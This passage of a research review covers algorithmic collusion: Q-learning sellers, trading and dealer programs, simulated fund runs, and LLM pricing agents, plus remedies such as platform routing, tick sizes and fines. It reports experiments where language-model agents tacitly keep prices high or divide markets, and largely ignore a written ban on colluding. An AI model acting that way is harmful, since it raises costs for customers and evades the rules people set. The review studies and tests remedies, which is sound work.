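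Firms might also design programs that cope better with new rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues gave each program only its own last price as input. When they then matched these programs with ones they hadn't trained with, the index was almost the same as in training. It was high only in some settings, mainly those with higher costs. Punishment can't explain these high prices, because a program with a fixed table can't respond to a rival's price if it doesn't have that price as input. Further learning reduced the sellers' profits, which suggests that they had been missing profitable price cuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms coordinating the design of their programs.

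Replacing the learning method may have a more lasting effect. Abada and colleagues found that three alternatives to Q-learning did not learn to cooperate. One of them, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them, consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a firm would have its own reason to switch, and its rivals might follow. Greater complexity isn't enough by itself. Sivachandran and Paleja replaced Q-learning's table with a neural network but kept its learning rule, and their sellers still colluded until CURB was added to their training.

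### Changing the rules of the market

Abada and Lambin report that a regulator can sometimes steer their battery market to a socially desirable outcome by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learn. Intervening during learning makes sense because the high-price pattern forms as exploration fades, so an early intervention has no coordinated habits to break. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a seller can't learn to collude with a rival that is still choosing prices at random, because such a rival doesn't punish anything.

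Online marketplaces have another option, because they decide which sellers customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest proposed rules that show lower-priced sellers more prominently. If both sellers charge 1.78 and the platform shows only the cheaper one, choosing at random when prices are equal, each earns 0.276 a period on average. A seller that cut its price one step, to 1.74, would be the only one shown and would earn 0.547. Without the rule, the best possible cut raised profit only from 0.323 to 0.355. The rule makes undercutting so profitable that a rival would need a much harsher punishment to deter it.

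Sivachandran and Paleja tested two such rules on Q-learning sellers. They trained sellers under each rule, then removed it and measured how the sellers behaved in the ordinary market. The collusion index was 0.88 for sellers trained without a rule, 0.07 for those trained under a rule based on current prices, and 0.04 for those trained under a rule that also used past prices.

The test doesn't show whether prices would stay low after the platform lifts the rule. Under the simpler rule, one seller charged about 1.45 on average and the other about 1.72. At those prices, the second seller earns about 0.17 in the ordinary market and could earn about 0.21 by roughly matching its rival. The sellers are therefore not in equilibrium once the rule is lifted, and further learning would change their prices. The test also doesn't measure how the rules perform while they are in force, which is how a platform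 would normally use them.

Sivachandran and Paleja also cite work by Brero, Mibuari and colleagues in which the platform learns its own policy instead of using a hand-written rule, treating the sellers as followers who respond to it. Any such remedy depends on a central platform that has the power to change the rules and wants lower prices.

In auctions, the equivalent of a high price is a low bid, which hurts the seller. Suppose two bidders each value an advertising slot at 10 and both bid 2, with a coin toss to decide the winner. Each makes 4 on average. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder that raises its bid to 3 makes 7. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid, it makes 8, and would still make 8 if it bid 10. In this format, bidding one's full value is never worse than any other bid, so a bidder gains nothing from keeping its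 bid low. Sivachandran and Paleja report that Banchio and Skrzypacz disrupted collusion in ad auctions by switching from the first-price to the second-price format. This switch has no direct equivalent for shops that post prices.

### From simulated sellers to real ones

The most obvious obstacle to applying these results is how long the programs take to learn. With moderate exploration, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites a market where prices change about once an hour, which would make that 97 years. According to the paper, real sellers need a couple of years to reach collusion, or fewer than 20,000 hourly prices. But Calvano and colleagues note that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that programs in financial markets could interact millions of times within days.

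Training pricing programs in a simulator first could save firms some time, though the re-matching experiments suggest that much of what a program learns with one rival is useless with another. Relearning took Calvano and colleagues' sellers tens of thousands of periods, which is still a few years at one price an hour. A real firm using ordinary Q-learning tables would therefore have to either learn very slowly in the market or start with a strategy that works poorly against its rivals.

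The results also depend on the researcher's choices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without giving the programs more time to learn, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller decline, to a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they let each session run until it settled. Their sellers also kept prices high when demand changed randomly. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell an ordinary price cut from a break with the usual pattern.

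Researchers also know little about the software that firms use. A simulation can show that a certain program can get stuck and that a certain remedy can free it, but not how often either happens in real markets. Some sellers may use language models, which don't learn from a table of this kind.

Investigators may find these studies' methods more useful than their numbers. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a copy of its market. The authorities could match it with unfamiliar rivals, force prices down and then up, and see how it responds. The same experiments would work on software built on neural networks, but investigators couldn't check every possible situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could do so because each table they checked had only 225 situations.

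## Simulations: trading and market-making algorithms

Shops can see their rivals' prices, but traders in a financial market mostly see a single price that depends on everyone's orders and on chance. This makes it harder for a trading program to detect that a rival has begun to compete, and to learn what its own actions are worth.

A dealer, or market maker, quotes a price at which it will buy an asset and a slightly higher price at which it will sell. The gap is called the spread, and customers in effect pay half of it on each trade. Exchanges allow prices to move only in fixed steps, called ticks. Informed traders know something about what the asset is worth, so dealers tend to lose money to them. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

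### Traders that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate informed traders as Q-learning programs. Each period, the programs trade a new asset that expires when the period ends. They are given its value and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders add random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total. Another group of investors ignores information about the asset's value and buys more when the price is low.

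The baseline simulation has two informed programs. With many investors who ignore the news, each unit the programs buy raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its average. Leaving out noise, the model's formulas give these results:

| What the two programs do | Units bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 each | 0.67 | 56 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 each | 0.50 | 62.5 each |
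| One competes, the other holds back | 167 and 125 | 0.58 | 69 and 52 |

In a single period, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The price reflects only half of the good news when both programs hold back, compared with two thirds when they compete.

Two mechanisms can keep the programs holding back. One is punishment triggered by the price. Each program receives the previous period's price and the asset's true value in that period, so it can detect whether the price moved further than it would have if both had held back. If it did, both programs compete for a while. With the figures in the table, a program that competes while the other holds back gains about 7 in profit once, then loses about 7 in each period of punishment, so a few periods are enough to deter it from competing.

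The programs reach this pattern without planning it. While they are still exploring heavily, aggressive trading earns the most against a rival that acts at random, so both start by trading aggressively. This lowers the profit from aggressive trading, and their estimates of it fall. Through occasional exploration, they then find that holding back earns more after a moderate price move. Both begin to hold back after such moves, which keeps later price moves moderate and so sustains the pattern. After a large price move, their estimates still rank aggressive trading highest, and it works as a punishment.

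Price-triggered punishment can sustain collusion only if the programs can tell from the price when a rival has started competing. In the low-noise setting, noise traders typically move the price by about 0.0002, while a program that competes alone moves it by 0.08, which is easy to detect. In the high-noise setting, noise typically moves the price by 0.2, so a large move is more likely to be chance than the result of a rival's trading. Dou and colleagues prove that price-triggered punishment cannot sustain collusion when noise is high. It also fails when few investors ignore the news. The market maker then focuses on setting an accurate price, and informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, so the price reveals little about any one of them.

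The programs nevertheless held back in these markets too, because of errors in learning. In the high-noise setting, chance typically moves the profit from competing (167 units) by about 33 up or down, and the profit from holding back (125 units) by 25. The program gives each new result a weight of 1 per cent in its estimate of profit. By a rough calculation that ignores future profit, its estimate for competing is then typically off by 2.4. That error is large relative to the true difference, since competing against a rival that also competes earns only 3.5 more than holding back. In the low-noise setting, the typical error is about 0.002.

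Errors of this size do more damage because the programs correct overestimates better than underestimates. If bad luck makes a program's estimate for an action too low, it stops choosing the action and the error remains. After good luck, it keeps choosing the action, and later results bring the estimate back down. Aggressive trades have the most variable profits, so the programs are most likely to drop them. The result is a self-confirming equilibrium. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence".

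More market noise therefore weakens collusion through punishment and strengthens collusion through learning errors. Giving future profit more weight can also help to tell the two apart, because it increases the first but has little effect on the second. Having fewer informed traders increases both.

Both mechanisms also harm the market in similar ways. The more the programs collude, the less the price reflects the asset's value and the more a given noise order moves it. In the two-trader example, moving from competition to a perfect cartel increases the pricing error from a third of the news to half of it. It also reduces the variance of informed orders, relative to that of noise orders, by 44 per cent. The simulated programs fall between these extremes. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that when punishment sustains collusion, the extra profit comes mainly from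 investors who ignore the news, and when learning errors sustain it, mainly from noise traders.

Adding noise is therefore an unreliable remedy. A regulator might try to make past prices less useful to programs for monitoring each other, without making the programs' profits more random. Dou and colleagues' simulations do not test this, because they vary the amount of noise trading, which affects both.

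Changing how the programs learn looks more promising against the second mechanism. In the earlier version, collusive profits rise with the weight the programs give to new results, and the exploration rate matters little. If that weight were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the typical error in the example would be about 7.6, twice the advantage of competing. Averaging over more results would reduce the bias but also slow learning.

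Firms may not want better algorithms. Dou and colleagues argue that a trader with a better algorithm would push its rivals to improve theirs until nobody made much profit, so all of them do better with simple programs. Sticking with simple programs requires firms to look further ahead than their programs do. In the table, a trader that is the only one to start competing gains about 7 a period until its rivals adapt, which may be reason enough to switch.

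Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion. Collusion means a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, and Dou and colleagues say their programs have neither an agreement nor an intention. The objection has some force for the second mechanism, in which no program deters another. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' stricter sense.

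Large traders ordinarily limit their buying because their own orders move the price. The competitive benchmark already includes this effect, which is why the price rises by only 0.67 when the asset is worth 1 more. The programs buy even less than they would under that benchmark. This costs other traders money, and a ban on secret agreements would not stop it.

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, far too long for learning in a live market. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in live ones. But the programs in their study all learned together, and in the main simulations they had identical settings. In the pricing simulations, programs trained together often stopped colluding when paired with programs they hadn't trained with, and trading programs from different firms might do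 the same.

### Why dealers' spreads can stay wide

Dealers can also learn to charge too much. Cont and Xiong found tacit collusion among market-making algorithms, according to *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025). Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied Q-learning dealers that don't remember past prices. Like the sellers studied by Asker and colleagues, these dealers can't punish a rival for undercutting them, so if their spreads stay above the competitive level, the more likely cause is a mistaken estimate of what each price earns.

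Bad luck can produce that mistake here too. A dealer that quotes a narrower spread wins more orders, so it loses more when an informed trader arrives. A few early losses can lower its estimate of the profit from narrow spreads so far that it stops trying them. If the same happens to its rivals, they all end up quoting wide spreads.

A wide spread does not prove that an equilibrium is bad, however. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* that spreads also pay dealers for losses to informed traders and for the risk of holding assets whose price may fall. A rule that punished every wide spread could make dealers quote spreads too narrow for the risk they take.

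Tick size affects how much dealers gain by undercutting. Suppose two dealers each lose 1 cent per order to informed traders, and the one with the narrower spread gets every order. If both charge 3 cents a trade and split the orders, each makes 2 cents on half the orders, or 1 cent per order on average. With a tick of 1 cent, a dealer that undercuts can charge at most 2 cents, which leaves it 1 cent on every order, so it gains nothing. The dealers can therefore keep charging 3 cents even if neither would punish undercutting and neither is making a mistake. If both charged 4 cents, either would gain by undercutting.

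With a tick of half a cent, the highest charge they can sustain in this way is 2 cents. In general, the highest margin that N such dealers can keep is N/(N − 1) ticks, rounded down to a price the exchange allows. A smaller tick lowers that limit, but it gives the programs more prices to try, so learning takes longer. It also doesn't correct an old estimate that makes a narrower spread look unprofitable.

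Exchange fees can also change what dealers quote. Under a maker-taker system, the exchange charges the customer a fee and pays a rebate to the dealer whose quote the customer accepts. In the example with a 1-cent tick, a 1-cent rebate cancels the dealers' losses, so the highest charge they can sustain falls from 3 cents to 2, but the customer's total stays at 3 cents because of the 1-cent fee. With a fee and rebate of half a cent each, the total would fall to 2.5 cents. But if the dealers' losses were 1.5 cents per order, the same half-cent fee and rebate would raise the total from 3 cents to 3.5, because the dealers could not change their quotes by half a tick.

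These figures assume that dealers respond to the new payoffs. If their programs kept quoting 3 cents, customers would pay 4 cents, including the 1-cent fee. A rule can therefore look harmful before dealers adapt and neutral afterwards, or the other way round.

### Routing orders to narrower quotes

Wu and colleagues test a rule that a trading venue could impose without inspecting or changing the dealers' software. The venue sometimes sends more customer orders to the dealers with the narrowest quotes. It announces how strongly it will favor them before the dealers quote, and total customer demand stays the same.

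The simulated market has ten dealers, which can charge from 1 to 7 ticks a trade (half the spread). When the venue does not intervene, it divides orders equally whatever the dealers charge. When it intervenes with strength u, between 0 and 1, a dealer's share of the orders is

(1 − 0.5u)/10 + 0.5u × (the dealer's score)

The scores add up to 1 and fall steeply with each tick above the narrowest quote. If u is 0.8 and nine dealers charge 7 ticks, a dealer that charges 6 gets about 40 per cent of the orders instead of 10. Its revenue per customer order rises from 0.7 ticks to 2.4, but it also takes on more risk.

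The venue intervenes at about one decision in five, and aims for times when risk is low and gives dealers little reason to charge a lot. It chooses these times using a score based on how much the price has moved recently. The reference price typically moves by 0.75 ticks between decisions in low-risk periods and by 4 ticks in high-risk periods. The score does not use the current spread, because spreads also widen when risk rises.

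Testing such a rule on dealers that have stopped learning could understate or overstate its benefit. If all ten charge 7 ticks, routing cannot favour anyone, and the test would find no benefit. Dealers that could still learn might discover that charging 6 brings in far more orders. Suppose instead that one dealer already charges 5 and the rest charge 7. At a strength of 0.8, routing immediately lowers the average charge from 6.8 to about 6.1. But the cheaper dealer could then learn that charging 6 still wins it 40 per cent of the orders. If it raised its charge to 6 and nobody else changed, the average would go back up to 6.6.

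To measure the effect after adaptation, Wu and colleagues trained 20 populations of dealers without intervention. They then copied each population and retrained each copy under a different rule, with the same amount of training. One copy faced interventions timed for low-risk periods, and another faced interventions of the same strengths at random times. Any difference between these two copies therefore comes from the timing and how dealers adapted to it, not from the amount of intervention.

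Low-risk timing lowered the cost of low-risk trades in all 20 populations, but customers trading in high-risk periods paid more:

| Trades | Cost with random timing (ticks) | Cost with low-risk timing (ticks) | Change per trade (ticks) | Change in customers' total cost per simulated session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 6.347 | 6.307 | −0.040 | −48 |
| High-risk | 6.309 | 6.440 | +0.131 | +66 |
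| All | 6.342 | 6.351 | +0.009 | +18 |

High-risk trades became more expensive because fewer interventions fell in high-risk periods, 9 per cent instead of 19. The cost of each high-risk trade rose by more than three times as much as the cost of each low-risk trade fell. Nearly three quarters of trading took place in low-risk periods, so the total increase was only 66/48, or about 1.38, times the total saving. The venue should therefore prefer this timing only if it weights a tick of low-risk cost more than 1.38 times as heavily as a tick of high-risk cost.

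There is a case for doing so. Under random timing, dealers' charges in low-risk periods were almost all profit beyond their losses and inventory costs. In high-risk periods, those losses and costs took up about 40 per cent of the charge. If the venue's concern grows with the square of the excess profit, low-risk cost gets about 1.57 times the weight of high-risk cost, which is enough to justify the timing. A venue that only wanted customers to pay less in total would reject the timing in this setting.

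The trade-off varied between markets. With 20 dealers, or when a small share of orders always went to the narrowest quote, low-risk timing also lowered total cost. The same happened in a new set of ten-dealer populations, so the number of dealers alone does not explain the difference. High-risk trades became more expensive in every case.

Wu and colleagues broke other parts of the rule, one at a time. When dealers saw the previous announcement instead of the current one, low-risk cost rose by 0.034 ticks. When the venue gave each dealer the orders that another dealer's quote had earned, low-risk cost rose by 0.224 ticks. Dealers evidently need to receive the reward for their own low quotes. The two increases can't be used to rank the parts of the rule by importance, because they also depend on how disruptive each change was. Routing by quote all the time, instead of only some of the time,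 greatly increased the dealers' inventory penalties.

The gain of 0.040 ticks is less than 1 per cent of the cost, and it measures only the benefit of better timing. For dealers that could retrain completely, Wu and colleagues also compared the rule with no intervention. Most of the reduction in cost came from intervening occasionally, and good timing added less.

In the main experiment, retraining meant that each dealer kept its original policy and learned only an adjustment to it. When dealers could change their whole policy, the average benefit of good timing was larger, at 0.114 ticks, but much less certain, and it appeared in nine of ten populations. With another learning method, which trained each dealer independently, the average benefit was positive but the result was inconclusive. None of the tests shows what would happen over much longer retraining.

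The market's rules also partly cause its wide spreads. Without intervention, dealers have no reason to charge less because doing so brings them no extra orders. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this design weakens competition. Good timing still lowered low-risk cost by about 0.055 ticks when 5 or 10 per cent of orders always followed the quotes, but in many real markets most orders go to the best price.

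To test whether dealers punish undercutting, the researchers forced one dealer to charge less for a short time in 400 simulated sessions. Spreads were wide again within ten decisions in about 96 per cent of sessions. The dealer that had undercut the others did not lose orders afterwards, and rivals did not detectably lower their charges in response. Wide spreads therefore return after a disturbance, as lock-in requires, but the threat of retaliation does not seem to restore them. A venue that wanted narrower spreads would probably have to keep rewarding them, because a brief period of low charges had no lasting effect.

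### Investors that learn to panic

Wide spreads and cautious trading benefit the programs at others' expense, but Anand and colleagues study a case in which the programs harm themselves. Thirty programs each hold a share in a mutual fund, alongside 20 passive investors who never sell. Each program can redeem its share for 1 now or stay invested. To pay those who leave, the fund must sell assets at a loss, which lowers the return for those who stay.

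If W investors redeem, each of those who stay receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. If nobody else redeems, staying is better when θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 programs all redeem, it is better only when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, both "all stay" and "all redeem" are equilibria. At 0.7, for example, everyone gets 1.4 by staying and 1 by redeeming, so a run on the fund is a bad equilibrium for the investors themselves.

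When the return was certain, the Q-learning investors did fairly well. They all switched from redeeming to staying at about the point where staying is the better reply to investors who choose at random, which is a θ of roughly 0.56 by the formula. They therefore chose the risk-dominant equilibrium, which also pays more through most of the range with two equilibria. Exploration makes agents respond to others who are acting at random, which helps here but hurts in the A/B game.

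The researchers then changed the return so that the fund paid in full with probability θ and otherwise defaulted and paid nothing to investors who had stayed. The average return was the same, so investors who care only about the average should behave as before. But the Q-learning programs redeemed far more often, even when θ was so high that staying was better whatever the others did.

The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the other 29 programs redeem. Staying then pays 1.31 four times in five and nothing otherwise. The average is about 1.05, slightly more than redeeming pays. Each new result has a weight of 10 per cent in the program's estimate, so a single default lowers an accurate estimate from 1.05 to 0.94, and the program starts to redeem. From then on, it learns what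 staying would have earned only when it explores.

If the others all stayed, the average return would be 1.6, and it would take five defaults in a row to push an accurate estimate below 1. But each program that switches to leaving makes the fund sell more assets, which lowers the return for the rest and brings them closer to leaving too. As exploration fades, the estimates that are still too low mostly stay that way.

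The interaction makes the problem worse but is not its only cause. In an earlier version of the study, Anand and colleagues found that a single Q-learning program, with no other active investors, also redeemed too often when the fund could default. And when θ is above 0.76, "all redeem" is not a Nash equilibrium, because any one investor would gain on average by staying. As in Asker and colleagues' pricing simulations, wrong estimates keep the pattern in place. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues contrast this "lose-lose" result with collusion, in which the programs gain.

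The researchers also gave the decision to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy read a description of the payoffs and chose once, without prior experience. Default risk hardly affected the choices, because the model mostly compared average returns. All the copies redeemed when θ was low and stayed when it was high. Between the two thresholds, they often split, even though they had the same prompt and the randomness setting was zero. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to stay and some expected them to redeem.

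Less precise information made the LLM investors agree more. When each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the exact value, their beliefs about one another converged, and most switched from redeeming to staying when θ was close to the threshold that theory predicts, about 0.57 by the paper's formula. This fits a standard result in economics, that small private differences in information can leave only one equilibrium where common knowledge allows two. The Q-learning programs did not benefit, and redeemed more often when their information was noisy.

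These LLM results show which equilibrium the agents choose the first time, but not whether they would remain in a run once they had seen one, or whether private information would get them out. Testing either would require repeated play with a record of earlier rounds.

Anand and colleagues raise the possibility of a "kill switch" to stop a panic among Q-learning investors, but do not test one. Whether its effect lasted would depend on what the programs learned while it was on. If it turned them off, they would restart with the same estimates, and the run could resume. If it blocked redemptions but let the programs record the returns from staying, it would work like forced exploration by all of them at once. With θ at 0.8, an estimated return from staying that had fallen to 0.94 would rise to about 1.37 on average after ten such rounds. The higher estimates would then favor staying when the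 block ended, and because all the programs would be staying, the higher return would continue.

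## Experiments: language models setting prices against each other

A Q-learning seller needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high, but a language model is already trained and can choose a plausible price almost at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let pairs of LLM agents set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Prices settled well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although nothing in the instructions suggested colluding.

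In each round, an agent's prompt gives its unit cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and a record of the last 100 rounds. The record contains both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The prompt also includes the agent's notes from the previous round, one set of plans and one of insights. The agent explains its thinking, rewrites its notes and sets a price. The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or the fact that the rival is a program, and the two agents can communicate only through their prices.

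The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had the market to itself. When the researchers erased its notes after every round, GPT-4 found that price in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.

### Small changes of wording

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore many strategies. The "profit prompt" also told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The "undercutting prompt" added that the agent could try risky or aggressive prices, and that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

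In 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were considerably higher, sometimes above the joint-maximum price of about 1.92, and profits were close to the maximum. When asked whether pricing below the competitor would sell more, the agents with the profit prompt answered yes all 20 times, so a lack of information doesn't explain their high prices.

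The prompt's wording also affected profits in auctions. Pairs of agents bid in first-price auctions for an item that both valued equally. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 per cent when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

Economists would expect impatient sellers to find collusion harder, so Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express worry about a price war. But even a very patient investor prefers profit sooner, so the instruction may have been too weak to make the agents impatient.

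Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the collusion index about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's but still far from competitive. Cahyono ran five such markets with GPT-6-Luna. Three colluded, and two stayed above even the joint-maximum price. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small model with 7 billion weights also colluded, even though its agents started within 0.05 of the competitive price. Adding noise, if anything, made the collusion worse. Random changes in demand didn't prevent high prices in Fish and colleagues' market either.

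### What the agents write, and what they do

The agents' notes suggest that fear of a price war helps keep prices high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing an agent's written plans would change its prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced one agent's plans with a warning against price wars, deleted its insights and had it choose a price again. On average, the new price was 0.039 higher than the original. When the replacement text advised undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. They deleted the insights in both cases, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

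The agents' actual retaliation was weak. When one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by an average of about 0.01 with the profit prompt and about 0.002 with the undercutting prompt. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.60. If the rival responds as the profit-prompt agents did on average, its price will eventually fall to only about 1.74, and the seller that made the first cut will then earn 0.340 a round instead of 0.323.

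The agents might respond more strongly to a large price cut than this average suggests. If they don't, they overestimate the risk of a price war but seldom test it. That would be closer to a self-confirming equilibrium than to collusion sustained by punishment.

### Sellers that differ

In most of these runs, both sellers used the same model and the same prompt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ, mainly using a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. They ran each pairing ten times, ending a run when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

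| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% |
| Large and small model, both patient | 1.775 | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.619 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.576 | 7% |
| LLM and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% |
| LLM and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% |
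| Both impatient | 1.472 | 0% |

Prices never settled in the markets with a Q-learning program, so those two rows give the lower of the sellers' prices in the final round.

Keppo and colleagues chose to vary patience and information because theory says that both matter for punishment. Suppose the sellers would return to competitive prices for good after detecting a cut. Each then keeps its price high only if its discount factor is at least

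(D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)]

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit at the high price, N the competitive profit and ρ the chance that the rival detects the cut. For the two imaginary sellers who earned 9, 5 and 1 in these three cases, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if the rival notices only one cut in four. An impatient seller is always below the threshold, and a seller whose rival can't see its prices has little reason to fear punishment.

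In one run with unequal information, the informed seller tried 1.65, saw that its rival stayed at 1.60, and eventually settled at 1.55. According to the demand formula, the uninformed seller could then have earned about 3 per cent more by charging 1.51, but it couldn't see that its rival had undercut it. So unequal information removed much of the collusion but also kept one seller from competing fully.

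The difference in model size gave the sellers different roles, though both remained patient and able to see each other's prices. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. They took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two large models, but the final price was almost the same.

Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning program disrupted collusion because it couldn't interpret the LLM's attempts to signal cooperation. Another possible explanation is that they had trained it against another Q-learning program, and programs trained this way usually stop colluding when they meet an unfamiliar rival. A thousand rounds is also very little time for Q-learning to adapt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an LLM and a Q-learning program would stay competitive if they learned together for longer.

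### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three, four and five patient LLM agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 throughout. In this market, the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Solving the demand formula for each number of sellers gives larger increases:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Increase | Share of the gap to the joint-maximum price |
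|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers reached a price of 2.00, exactly what a cartel would choose, perhaps because it is an easy number to agree on without talking. With five sellers, prices didn't settle within 1,000 rounds, and the five-seller figure is again the lowest price in the final round. Adding sellers beyond three seems to weaken collusion, but much less than the published percentages suggest.

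Price increases can also be a poor measure of how well sellers are colluding. In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57 per cent above the competitive price. With one patient and one impatient agent, the average was 2.00. Keppo and colleagues take this as further evidence that differences between agents weaken collusion. But a price of 2.31 drives away so many customers that if both sellers charge it, each earns about 0.24, barely more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price. At 2.00, each earns about 0.33, nearly the maximum. Both customers and sellers were therefore better off with the mixed pair.

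### Sellers using different companies' models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested diversity more directly, in markets with four sellers, each running a cheap model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. The sellers ran four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, without stopping early when prices settled.

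| Models in the market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 |
| GPT only | −0.15 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.02 |

GPT's figure is negative because its sellers charged 2.62 on average, well above the joint-maximum price of 2.05, and so lost customers.

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were in the market mattered more than whether they were mixed. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped adjusting them. Markets with Gemini tended to start and end at higher prices. GPT sellers kept changing their prices,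 which kept the other sellers from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Lee had too few runs to be confident about most of the individual combinations, but the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the single-model average.

Like Keppo and colleagues, Lee found that two different language models can keep prices high, and that one may lead while the other follows. The two studies differ on which model benefits. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model set the price level and later undercut its follower slightly. In Lee's markets, Gemini raised prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them. DeepSeek charged about 6 cents less than Gemini, and Gemini usually didn't respond.

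Lee's four-seller markets also show that having more competitors doesn't guarantee low prices, since sellers in the Claude and Gemini markets captured most of the extra profit. To use diversity as a remedy, a regulator would have to know how particular models behave together, and that knowledge would soon be out of date because firms keep replacing their models.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

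An obvious remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a rule backed by penalties. Two firms repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, and each could make a different one more cheaply than its rival. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that LLM agents tend to divide this kind of market, with each firm taking over one product.

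The researchers tested three models in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. They compared each run with the competitive equilibrium and scored it from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and how much more each product was concentrated in one firm.

Without a rule, the average grade was 3.10, and 50 per cent of runs reached the severe grade of 4. With a written ban on colluding, dividing markets and restricting output, the average was 3.02, and 44.4 per cent of runs were severe. The effect varied by model. The average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

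Under the enforced rule, a separate program checked the firms' output each round. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Firms could regain good standing by spreading their production again. The average grade fell to 1.82, with declines in all six pairings, and only 5.6 per cent of runs were severe.

The fines are meant to remove the gain from dividing the market, so that an agent that cares only about profit has reason to comply. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 300 a round and there is an even chance of a penalty, the penalty must cost it at least 600. In practice, the threat alone wasn't enough, and the program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, acting in 81 of the 90 runs.

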